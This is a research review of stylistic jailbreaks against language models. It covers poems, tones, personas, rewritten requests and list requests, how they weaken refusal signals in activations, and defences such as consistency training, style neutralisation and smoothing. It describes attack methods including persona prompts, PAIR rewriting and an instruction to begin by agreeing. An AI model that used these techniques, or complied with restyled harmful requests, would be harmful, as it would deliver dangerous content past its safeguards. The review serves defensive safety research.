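The first result is more convincing. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless instruction, but a refusal might also begin with it, so the refusal direction could have produced it regardless of what the model had registered about harm. In a forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making words that express refusal more likely.

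### Which signal do jailbreaks weaken?

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal overall, but some left a strong harm signal. This seems to conflict with an earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), which tested 25 types of jailbreak on four models and found that the successful ones usually lowered the harm signal. But Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the marker that ends the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal signal, so part of the measured drop in harm was probably a drop in refusal. When they averaged over every position in the instruction instead, the drop was smaller in three of the four models.

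The size of the drop in the harm signal also poorly predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed. A jailbreak that gave Qwen1.5 14B the persona of an evil confidant lowered the signal comparatively little but succeeded 97% of the time. Wei and colleagues' "poems" attack, which leaves the harmful request in prose, was among the attacks that lowered the signal most, but it succeeded only 30–63% of the time.

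Two studies from 2026 measure harm and refusal at separate positions. Chowdhury and colleagues studied role play, and they included the control that the verse study lacks. For every harmful request they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, and put both into the same role-play prompts. The difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless versions is a harm signal from which most of the effect of the role play cancels out. If $r$ is that difference for plain requests and $\delta$ the difference under role play, the share of the signal that survives is

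$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means full strength in the original direction, and 0 means that nothing is left.

In the later layers of three models, when role play turned a refusal into an answer, 75–80% of the harm signal remained at the request, but only 9–14% remained at the markers before the answer. When the model refused despite the role play, 26–30% remained at those markers. These results are consistent with the idea that the model registers harm at the request, but the signal doesn't reach the point where the answer starts.

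Part of that contrast is unavoidable, however, because the model processes text from left to right, so nothing after the request can change the activations at the request. In these prompts, the task, rules and output instructions all come afterwards. Adding them to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 54 percentage points on average, more than any other addition the paper highlights, but could not have changed the harm signal at the request. In a poem, the style runs through the request from the first word, so the fact that the harm signal stays strong under role play is little reason to expect the same in verse.

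*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks, one of them close to a paraphrase attack, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Attack | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona with no rules | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues. The rewriting result, which is the most relevant to verse, suggests the opposite, since the model apparently does not represent a reworded request as harmful. It is also puzzling that the refusal signal was present in these successful attacks, because that is hard to reconcile with a direction that controls refusal. Perhaps the rewritten prompts shared some other property with refused ones, or perhaps the signal was too weak to matter.

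Chua and colleagues also measured the signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The harm signal had returned for the persona and rewriting attacks, and partly for the code attack, but it did not stop the answer already under way. For the rewriting attack, a simple explanation is that the answer states openly what the request had obscured.

The verse study's evidence fits the rewriting pattern better than the persona pattern. When Sorokoletova and colleagues put explicit terms into the poems, refusals tended to return, as expected if metaphor had kept the model from registering the harm. A model could answer a harmful poem without registering the harm because it can work out what the poem asks for without producing activations like those for a blunt harmful request. But explicit words might also strengthen a harm signal that was already present but too weak to cause a refusal, so the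 vocabulary test can't settle which explanation is right.

### Experiments that could decide

Harmless poems are the first thing to add. A researcher would write four versions of each item, with a harmful and a harmless goal in both prose and verse, and match the poems for length, metaphor and line breaks. The researcher could then use Chowdhury and colleagues' measure to find how much of the harm signal remains in verse, both at the end of the request and at the markers.

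The harm signal should come from examples in both formats. A signal derived only from blunt prose might measure bluntness instead of harm, and the guard model Karne examined seems to have treated bluntness as a sign of harm.

Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest a second experiment, which is to look for a "poetic" direction in the activations and weaken it. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activations for prose from those for verse, and harmless pairs are best for this because they keep harm out of the result. The researcher would then subtract the direction $v$ from the activations for harmful poems,

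$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and see whether the model starts to refuse them.

The reverse test, adding $v$ to a blunt prose request, may be more informative because it would leave every explicit word in place. If the model then stopped refusing, the reason could not be that the style had hidden those words.

| Test | If metaphor hides the harm | If verse itself blocks refusal |
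|---|---|---|
| Harm signal at the end of a harmful poem | Weak | Strong |
| Poems that keep the blunt words | Mostly refused | Often answered |
| Prose with the poem's metaphors | Often answered | Mostly refused |
| Weakening the verse direction in poems | Few refusals return | Many refusals return |
| Adding the verse direction to blunt prose | Still refused | Often answered |

Both explanations may be partly right, in which case the results would fall between the two columns. Some experiments would not help to choose between the explanations. For example, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced activations at the markers with those from another version of the same prompt, and a researcher could do the same with a poem and its prose original. If the model then refused the poem, that would confirm that the markers matter, but it would not favour either explanation because both predict a refusal.

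Experiments that alter activations also need controls, because almost any disturbance can stop an attack. When Ball and colleagues subtracted a random vector from the activations during successful jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 100% to between 57% and 71%, in some cases because the answers were garbled. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a similar problem with an attack that writes the opening of the model's answer for it. Restoring the full activations brought back every refusal, but so did a control that used activations from harmless prompts. In two separate tests, adding only the harm direction restored 34 and 17 percentage points more refusals than adding a random vector of the same size, so that direction had some effect of its own.

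Another check is whether the model still answers harmless poems after an edit that weakens a verse direction. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, an edit that countered the effect of a role-play scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 34 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 87 on Gemma 2 9B. If weakening a verse direction also raised refusals of harmless poems, the renewed refusals of harmful ones would show only that the edit makes the model refuse more requests of all kinds.

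## Why does safety training leave refusal dependent on style, and can training fix it?

Training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in a particular style if it includes many harmless requests in that style and few refusals of harmful ones. Fine-tuning experiments support this explanation, and training on a few dozen refusals in that style can repair the weakness. There is less evidence that any training method protects against styles its designers did not anticipate.

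### Does asking for a list weaken refusals?

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested whether style affects how models respond to undisguised harmful requests. They took 2,134 requests from seven jailbreak benchmarks and had GPT-4o split each one into a style phrase, such as "create a list of", and a core intent. They sent both the full request and the core intent alone to 36 models.

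The attack success rate was higher for the full request in 32 of the 36 models. It rose most for Mistral's models, and rose only slightly or fell for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the increase.

"Style" here mostly means the form of answer the user asks for, such as a poem, rather than the form of the request. The results apply to requests written as poems only if models react to them much as they react to requests for poems.

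Removing the style phrase may also remove the request. "Create a list of wool detergents" is an instruction, but "wool detergents" is only a topic, and a model might reply by asking what the user wants to know. If the topic were harmful, that reply would count as safe. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt is a request for a script, and the bare intent doesn't mention one. These omissions may be why models gave fewer unsafe answers to the bare intents.

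Xiao and colleagues also ran a controlled test that partly answers this objection. They chose 50 core intents by hand and added a request for one of six styles.

| Requested style | Average rise in ASR over the bare intent (points) |
|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 |
| News story | 13.4 |
| Poem | 10.2 |
| Legal document | 5.1 |
| Code | 3.5 |
| List | 1.5 |

The baseline is still a bare intent, so each of the six phrases adds an instruction as well as a style. A plain instruction such as "explain how to" would have been a better baseline. But the added instruction can't explain why the phrases' effects differ so much, because all six have one. Shakespearean English still raises the rate by 27 points when the list phrase is used as a rough neutral baseline. The control therefore supports an effect for some styles, but gives little evidence that "create a list of" weakens refusals,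 since that phrase raises the rate by only 1.5 points.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the rise in ASR with relative attention, which is the average attention to tokens in the style phrase minus the average attention to tokens in the intent. Across the 35 models whose attention they could read, the two had a moderate rank correlation of 0.456. Models from the same family tended to resemble each other on both measures, so the evidence is weaker than 35 independent cases would provide. The correlation also doesn't show that attention to the phrase causes the unsafe answers.

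A more useful clue comes from the training data of OLMo, an open model family whose developers publish the instructions they train it on. Style phrases that raised the attack success rate shared more two-word sequences with those instructions than other style phrases did.

### Training on harmless lists and poems

To test whether exposure to a style weakens refusals, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers from GPT-4o. They prepared the same instructions in several styles, for example by putting "Create a list to" or "Write a poem to" in front of "Explain the role of analytics in marketing". They tested each fine-tuned model on the 2,134 harmful requests in every style.

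The attack success rate rose after every kind of fine-tuning, as earlier studies of fine-tuning on harmless data had found, but it rose most when the training style matched the test style. For example, a model trained on requests for poems became especially likely to answer harmful requests for poems. Adding more instructions without a style phrase to the training data removed much of this extra rise. Training on lists also weakened refusals in other styles. The attack success rate rose least after training on the original instructions, which had varied styles.

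After training on lists, the model was also more likely to answer harmful requests that asked for a list in different words, so it had learned more than a fixed phrase. The effect was much smaller for requests that shared an opening word with the training requests but didn't ask for a list.

This is good evidence that the style caused the effect, at least in one small model, because the researchers changed the style and kept the underlying instructions the same. They call the process superficial style alignment, and suggest that the model learns to associate a style with harmless intent. It's also possible that the model gets so much practice at starting lists or poems that it begins one before it can refuse. The experiment is consistent with both explanations.

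The experiment also started from a model that already had refusal training, so it shows how later training can damage refusals but only suggests how the original gap arose. Under the mismatched generalisation explanation, the gap exists because training includes too few refusals in unusual styles. This experiment shows that too many helpful answers in a style can also weaken refusals, so the balance between the two probably matters.

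### Why training settles for simple cues

Something similar may happen during safety training. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before answering) during reinforcement learning that rewarded safe behaviour. In the first 40 training steps, rewards rose quickly, but the model became much less safe without the chat template, the standard markers around a prompt, than with it. Between steps 40 and 100, this gap narrowed while over-refusal kept rising, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the model reacting to alarming words. After that, almost every answer earned the full reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

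If Liu and colleagues are right, the model scores almost perfectly in training by reacting to simple cues, and training then no longer pushes it to infer what the user wants. That would explain why explicit words had such a strong effect on refusals in the verse experiments. But they infer the three phases from the shape of the training curves, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the data.

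To fix this, Liu and colleagues first mask each word of a harmful request in turn and measure how much the probability of a refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests containing the most influential words, and the model is trained to answer them. A separate training term teaches the model to behave the same way when it can't attend to the chat template. They report that over-refusal fell by more than 58% and that the loss of safety without a template shrank by up to 72%. These gains are for harmless requests that contain alarming words and for prompts without a template, not for harmful requests that avoid alarming words.

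Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may also weaken its refusals of harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a dataset of harmless instructions, reworded so that a model tends to refuse them, and paired with helpful answers. Fine-tuning on this dataset substantially weakened refusals of harmful requests in three models. This happened only when the model's initial tendency to refuse differed enough from the helpful answers and the model could not learn to give those answers by relying on a narrow surface cue.

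### Adding refusals in the same style

Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, a defence that adds 50 safety examples to the fine-tuning data. Each pairs a refusal with a harmful request for a response in the same style as the rest of the data. In the main experiments, the other 10,000 examples were harmless, so refusals made up about 0.5% of the total. For ordinary datasets with many styles, GPT-4o extracts common style phrases from the data and works them into the safety examples.

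The researchers compared SafeStyle with five other defences on three models. This table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, after they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each style and tested it on harmful requests in that style.

| Defence | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28 | +39 | +34 | +57 | +13 | +36 |
| Safety examples in their original, varied styles | −3 | +17 | +5 | +10 | −7 | −2 |
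| Safety examples paraphrased to resemble the data | −2 | +22 | +7 | +9 | −5 | −2 |
| Safety instructions added after training | +2 | +11 | +17 | +31 | −27 | −4 |
| Freezing layers linked to safety | +16 | +25 | +26 | +32 | −14 | +25 |
| Limiting changes to the first tokens of answers | +1 | +1 | −1 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeStyle | −4 | −2 | −8 | −9 | −34 | −8 |

SafeStyle had the best safety result in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and training data, though often by a small margin. Limiting changes to the first tokens also kept the model about as safe as before, but generally left answer quality lower than SafeStyle did. On poems, for example, the win rate against GPT-4o's answers rose by 12 points with that method and by 17 with SafeStyle.

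Varied safety examples were enough for lists and code but not for poems, so developers can't safely assume that general refusal training will cover unusual forms.

The Shakespeare column is the most relevant to stylistic attacks. Before fine-tuning, the model already answered many harmful requests that asked for Shakespearean English. SafeStyle cut the rate by 34 points from that starting level, and by 50 points on Qwen2.5 3B. So 50 examples can repair an existing weakness as well as prevent new damage. But the quality test used ordinary instructions, so it would not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics.

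### Styles nobody anticipated

SafeStyle requires knowing the style in advance, which is reasonable for a company fine-tuning a model to write legal documents. But an attacker can choose any style, so Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on news or legal requests and tested it on the original harmful requests and on all six styles.

With SafeStyle, the average rate across the six styles fell by 1.6 points after news training and 1.5 points after legal training. With the ordinary varied safety examples, it fell by 1.0 and 0.9 points. These differences are tiny, and the average includes the style the model trained on.

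The averages are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Without a defence, news training raised the rate for news requests by 34 points. That alone would raise a six-style average by almost 6 points, but the published average rose by only 1.6. For both figures to be right, the rates for the other five styles must have fallen on average, yet in the earlier experiment harmless fine-tuning generally made models less safe. This test is therefore weak evidence that SafeStyle protects against unfamiliar styles.

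An older approach is to train on a wide range of attacks. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and combined them into new prompts for safety training. They also included harmless prompts that resembled the attacks in style, so that a model wouldn't learn to refuse the style itself. The past-tense remedy and the retrained guard models needed the same precaution. However, tactics collected from past conversations can't include styles that nobody has tried yet.

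Developers can also vary the refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes replacing a stock refusal in the training data with 15 phrasings, some formal, some brief and some sympathetic. The resulting models answered more harmless requests that looked harmful, but fewer than models trained only on the explanation for refusing, with no refusal sentence. Varied refusals may reduce over-refusal, but this result doesn't show whether a model recognises a harmful request in an unfamiliar style.

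### Consistency training

Another approach, consistency training, trains the model to respond the same way however a request is framed. It pairs a clean prompt that the model already handles well with a wrapped prompt that surrounds the same request with distracting material. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

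The version that works on outputs first has the original model answer the clean prompt. It then trains the model to give that answer, $y$, to the wrapped prompt by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{wrapped prompt}, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. If the clean prompt gets a refusal, the model learns to refuse the wrapped one. Since the answers come from the model itself, developers do not have to write new ones whenever their policy changes.

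The version that works on activations doesn't use an answer. It trains the model's activations for the wrapped prompt to match the original model's activations for the clean one:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(t,l)\in S}\left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean})\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector in the model being trained, $h^0$ is the corresponding vector in the original model, and $S$ covers every layer $l$ at the positions $t$ in the ending that both prompts share. Matching all positions made training unstable. When a jailbreak adds text at the end, the shared ending may be only the markers before the answer, but studies of activations find the refusal signal at those markers.

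Irpan and colleagues built wrapped prompts by adding role play to a harmful request, attaching text before or after it, or placing it among harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which a model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs for each model. The next table shows the results on two test sets. The harmless test prompts resembled jailbreaks.

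| Model | Unsafe answers: untrained (%) | Outputs (%) | Activations (%) | Harmless prompts answered: untrained (%) | Outputs (%) | Activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 | 97.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
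| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Training on outputs stopped far more jailbreaks but also caused more over-refusal. After this training, Gemini did not answer about a quarter of the harmless test prompts. Irpan and colleagues point out that some training settings gave a milder trade-off, and that developers would normally add harmless examples to limit over-refusal. The test used only 105 harmless prompts, chosen because they look suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

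The source of the target answers mattered less than the theory suggests. Training Gemini on an older model's answers cut unsafe answers to 11.2%, and the model still answered 87.5% of the harmless prompts. Gemma 3 4B gave unsafe answers 3.9% of the time after training on an older model's answers, compared with 33.7% after training on its own. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on disguised requests, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

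If a model answers the clean request unsafely, consistency training will teach it to answer the wrapped one unsafely too, so the researchers filtered their pairs. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. Some framing matters to the answer, like the deadline in the plea about the wool jumper.

### Requests rewritten from scratch

Irpan and colleagues mostly left the harmful request intact and added text around it, whereas a stylistic or paraphrase attack rewrites it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested both versions on rewritten requests, most of them from PAIR, an automated method in which one language model keeps revising a prompt until another answers it. The original and rewritten requests ended in different words, so the activation version compared only about six tokens,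 nearly all of them markers.

They trained five reasoning models on about 100 pairs each, along with 100 harmless prompts, and tested them on different harmful requests. After training on activations, four of the five gave unsafe answers to at most 4% of new rewrites. Three of the models had slightly higher rates after training on outputs instead. The models trained on activations also generally held up better when the researchers trained an attacker against each model, which reverses the ranking Irpan and colleagues found.

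The two studies used different models, prompts and training settings, so it's unclear what caused the reversal. Shah and colleagues suggest the cause is reasoning, because the output version has to teach the model a long chain of reasoning along with the answer, while the activation version acts just before the reasoning starts. The activation version lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by a few points, but that kind of test wouldn't detect refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming.

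The output version has another weakness, which is that the model practises on a fixed set of answers and may memorise their form. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write its own answer to the wrapped prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, then scores each token:

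$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{wrapped}, y_{<t}) - \log p_0(y_t \mid \text{clean}, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its answer, while the frozen copy gives it 0.01. The difference in log probability is $\log 60 \approx 4.1$, and training makes the model less likely to begin with "Sure".

On three models, unsafe answers to held-out rewrites fell from 32–38% to at most 1% with the new method and at most 4% with the output version. The methods differed mainly in their side effects. Training on outputs cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while the new method preserved much more of its ability. Han and colleagues also report that the new method better resisted a trained attacker, but their figures for the output version conflict. The abstract gives a defence rate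 of 87%, while the results section implies about 95%.

The new method needs more computing power because the model must generate new answers throughout training. The two studies come from overlapping teams at New York University, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

Other experiments test whether consistency carries over to new kinds of change, with mixed results. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that training on jailbreak outputs also made a model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user's mistaken views). But matching activations made a Gemma model worse at staying calm after repeated rejection. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) concerns a much smaller change, splitting the same text into different tokens. On Llama 3.2 3B, searching for a favourable split raised the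 success rate of a wrapped jailbreak from 4% to 25%. After consistency training, the same search gave a success rate of 2–5%.

Verse would be a harder test than any of these, because a developer can supply the plain version of a harmful poem during training, but afterwards the model has only the poem. A model that has learned to recognise the request behind the metaphors may refuse new harmful poems and still answer harmless ones, while one that has learned only to associate dense metaphor with refusal will refuse both.

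### Does reasoning first help?

A model that reasons before answering could, in principle, restate a poem plainly and then notice the request in it. Some developers already use a version of this idea called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Shah and colleagues describe it as a leading approach.

The evidence so far is discouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted with 76–88% balanced accuracy whether the model would refuse. Once the model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations seldom changed whether it refused.

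Some requests are easy to judge, so early predictability isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore also compared each model with reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same outcome either way, and reasoning didn't improve any model on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three of the models tended to comply more when they reasoned, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more.

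Ri and colleagues then tested nine defences that either insert safety reminders into the reasoning or train the model to reason about safety. None reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusal on any of the four models. On Qwen3 8B, for example, ThinkSafe cut unsafe answers from 87% to 31% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 45%. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports significant safety gains on another small Qwen model from directly rewarding good safety reasoning, but safety gains alone don't show that a method avoids this trade-off.

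These averages cover many kinds of prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning on restyled requests, for which there is little direct evidence. OpenAI's o1 models sometimes noted the possible harm in a past-tense question and answered anyway. Kimi K2 Thinking, another reasoning model, gave unsafe answers to 85% of the harmful tales that Bisconti and colleagues wrote. In their poetry study, reasoning models were among both the most and the least vulnerable. Reasoning alone doesn't prevent these attacks, but to measure how much it helps, researchers would need to give one model the same poems with reasoning on and off.

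An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that the model's state before reasoning may matter more. They replaced their trained models' reasoning with compliant reasoning from an untrained model. Models trained on outputs often followed that reasoning and gave a harmful answer, while those trained on activations generally still refused.

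## Does rewriting the input in plain language restore the safeguard?

In style neutralisation, one model restates a request in plain language before another answers it. In a test on 16 models, this cut the attack success rate for restyled requests by more than two thirds, though part of that fall may have other causes. Older defences reword a prompt but keep its framing, and the ones in a 2026 audit did little against fluent jailbreaks.

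### How the rewriting step works

Suppose a user sends the poem about the wine stain. The system passes it to a rewriting model, with instructions to restate the request neutrally and not to answer it. If the rewriter combines the poem's clues as a human reader would, it might return:

> How do I get red wine out of a grey wool jumper?

The answering model receives only the plain-language rewrite and replies as if the user had asked plainly. If the goal were harmful, the model would receive a blunt request of the kind it has learned to refuse.

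The rewriter can fail by keeping the imagery or by losing the goal of the request, for example by turning it into a question about how to wash grey wool. Both errors are more likely with verse than with an anxious tone, because the rewriter has to make the style plain and also restore the explicit words that Sorokoletova and colleagues found poems tend to avoid.

### The test on tones

Panda and Rai tested neutralisation on their 11 tones, but not on verse. GPT-4.1 both restyled the prompts and neutralised them, which may have made the restyling easier to undo. This table averages the published rates over the 16 models.

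| Prompt set | Plain (%) | Restyled (%) | Restyled, then neutralised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 5 | 29 | 8 |
| HarmBench | 10 | 36 | 11 |
| JailbreakHub | 32 | 49 | 6 |

On HarmBench, the average returned almost to the plain rate, but individual models varied. The rate for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 64.5% to 21.0%, which is still three times its plain rate of 7.0%. Grok 4's rate fell from 28.5% to 5.5%, well below its plain rate of 14.0%.

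Panda and Rai call these reductions causal evidence that style drives the jailbreaks, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts per request each rate includes. The restyled rates probably count a request as a success if any of its 11 versions, one per tone, worked. The paper does not say how many neutral versions each request had. If there were also 11, the fall is good evidence that tone matters. But if GPT-4.1 made only one, the drop from 11 attempts to one could explain the whole fall. A single restyled HarmBench prompt succeeded only 7% of the time on average, less often than the neutralised prompts did.

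### Did the rewriter weaken the requests?

On JailbreakHub, all 16 models gave fewer unsafe answers to the neutralised prompts than to the plain originals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 49.4% on the originals to 7.0% on the neutralised prompts. A neutral restatement should draw unsafe answers about as often as the plain request, so GPT-4.1 must have removed more than tone when it rewrote the prompts.

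The rewriter was told to be brief, so it may have dropped a persona or some other trick from the prompts, which came from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people posted online. But it could also have made the request vaguer or declined to restate it. In either case the answering model would give a harmless reply, which would count as a success for the defence. Panda and Rai told GPT-4.1 to preserve the meaning and added that sensitive questions were acceptable because they were for testing, but they do not report checking the rewrites.

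One way to estimate this effect is to paraphrase harmful requests that are already plain. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) used a small Mistral model to paraphrase 300 HarmBench requests. The attack success rate fell from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5 7B, which could be chance, and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama 3.1 8B, which is probably too large a fall to be chance. Since the requests had little style to remove, the paraphraser must have softened some of them or made the harm in others more obvious. A similar effect from GPT-4.1 would explain some, but not most, of the 25-point fall on HarmBench.

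A false reason can also survive the rewrite, as in the example that Panda and Rai gave the rewriter. An anxious user asks for offensive language and gives an invented medical condition as the reason. The neutral version removes the anxiety but keeps the condition and explains how it justifies the request.

### Earlier defences against gibberish

Rewriting began as a defence against suffixes found by automated search. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts that ended in a 20-token suffix. They reasoned that a paraphrase would preserve the readable request but not the exact tokens the attack depended on.

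| Model | Plain request (%) | With suffix (%) | With suffix, then paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca 7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

With paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco behaved about as they did without an attack. Paraphrasing could do little for Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request even without an attack. Alpaca answered slightly fewer requests with paraphrasing than it did without an attack, because ChatGPT sometimes recognised the harm and did not paraphrase the prompt. Style neutralisation has the same limit, since rewriting a request in plain language does not help if the model also answers the plain version.

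Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used the fragility of suffixes more directly. They found that changing 10% of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence copies the prompt several times, changes random characters in each copy, collects an answer to each one and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. If each of $N$ copies independently has a probability $\alpha$ of no longer working as an attack, the defence succeeds with probability

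$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% when $\alpha$ is 0.8, but 0.2% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely, so if most copies still work as attacks, using ten gives less protection than using one.

A fluent request is likely to have a low $\alpha$, because its meaning survives typing errors. Here is the plain question about the jumper with five of its 51 characters changed:

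> Hrw do I get a red wi!e stabn oft of a wool ju4per?

A capable model can still answer a harmful request after the defence has changed some of its characters. Changing enough characters to make the request unreadable would make honest requests unreadable too.

In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues kept the vote but replaced the typing errors with seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrase, summary and translation. Another puts every verb in the past tense, a change that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used as an attack the same year.

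Ji and colleagues tested the method on 50 fluent prompts from the automated attack PAIR, all of which had worked on an undefended Vicuna model. Of these, 40% still worked when the method used paraphrased copies, 28% when it used summaries, and 20% when a small trained network chose the type of rewriting for each prompt. They suggest that summaries help by removing a fictional setting, but the summary in their printed example keeps the fiction.

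### Working backwards from the answer

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that starts from the model's answer instead of the prompt. The system withholds the answer while a second model infers the user's likely request from that answer alone. The first model then receives the inferred request as a new prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal; otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

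For the wine poem, the answer would explain how to remove wine from wool, so the guess would be a plain question about how to do that, however obscure the poem. The attacker also has less control over the text that the second model reads. The method works only if the guess is accurate and the model refuses the plain question.

Wang and colleagues compared several defences against the persuasive rewrites that Zeng and colleagues had published. Without a defence, 92% of these attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5. The success rate fell to 80% with SmoothLLM, 62% with paraphrasing and 30% with back-translation.

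Their examples suggest why paraphrasing does worse than back-translation. In one, the attack gives the model a criminal persona and tells it to begin its reply by agreeing. The paraphraser changed much of the wording but kept both the persona and the instruction, and GPT-3.5 complied. Back-translation reduced the same attack to a short, blunt request, which GPT-3.5 refused.

### The 2026 audit

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, asked whether defences designed for gibberish can work on fluent jailbreaks. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, covering role play, hypothetical scenarios, paraphrases and requests split over several turns. They tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters each, producing 13,800 records. For each defence, they wrote down what property an attack must have for the defence to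 work and, before looking at the results, predicted what failure would look like if fluent prompts lacked that property.

| Defence | What it does | What the attack must be like | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters and takes a vote | Confined to a suffix that a few changes break | Locality |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and filters what remains | Confined to a short stretch at the end | Locality |
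| Semantic smoothing | Rewrites the prompt and takes a vote | Unable to survive a faithful rewrite | Semantic preservation |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Masks 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps and takes a vote | Unable to survive the refilling | Semantic preservation |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model rates as improbable | Statistically odd | Distribution |
| Sequential monitor | Keeps a running harm score during a conversation | Visibly more harmful from turn to turn | Distribution |

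Fluent jailbreaks generally lack these properties. The harmful content runs through the whole prompt, so there is no suffix to break or delete, and a faithful rewrite preserves that content. The prompt's statistics also resemble those of ordinary text.

The next table gives the attack success rates in per cent. The last column comes from four-turn attacks, so it isn't comparable with the others.

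| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-denoised | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter | Sequential monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 76 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 | 56 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 | 60 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
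| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 42.1 |

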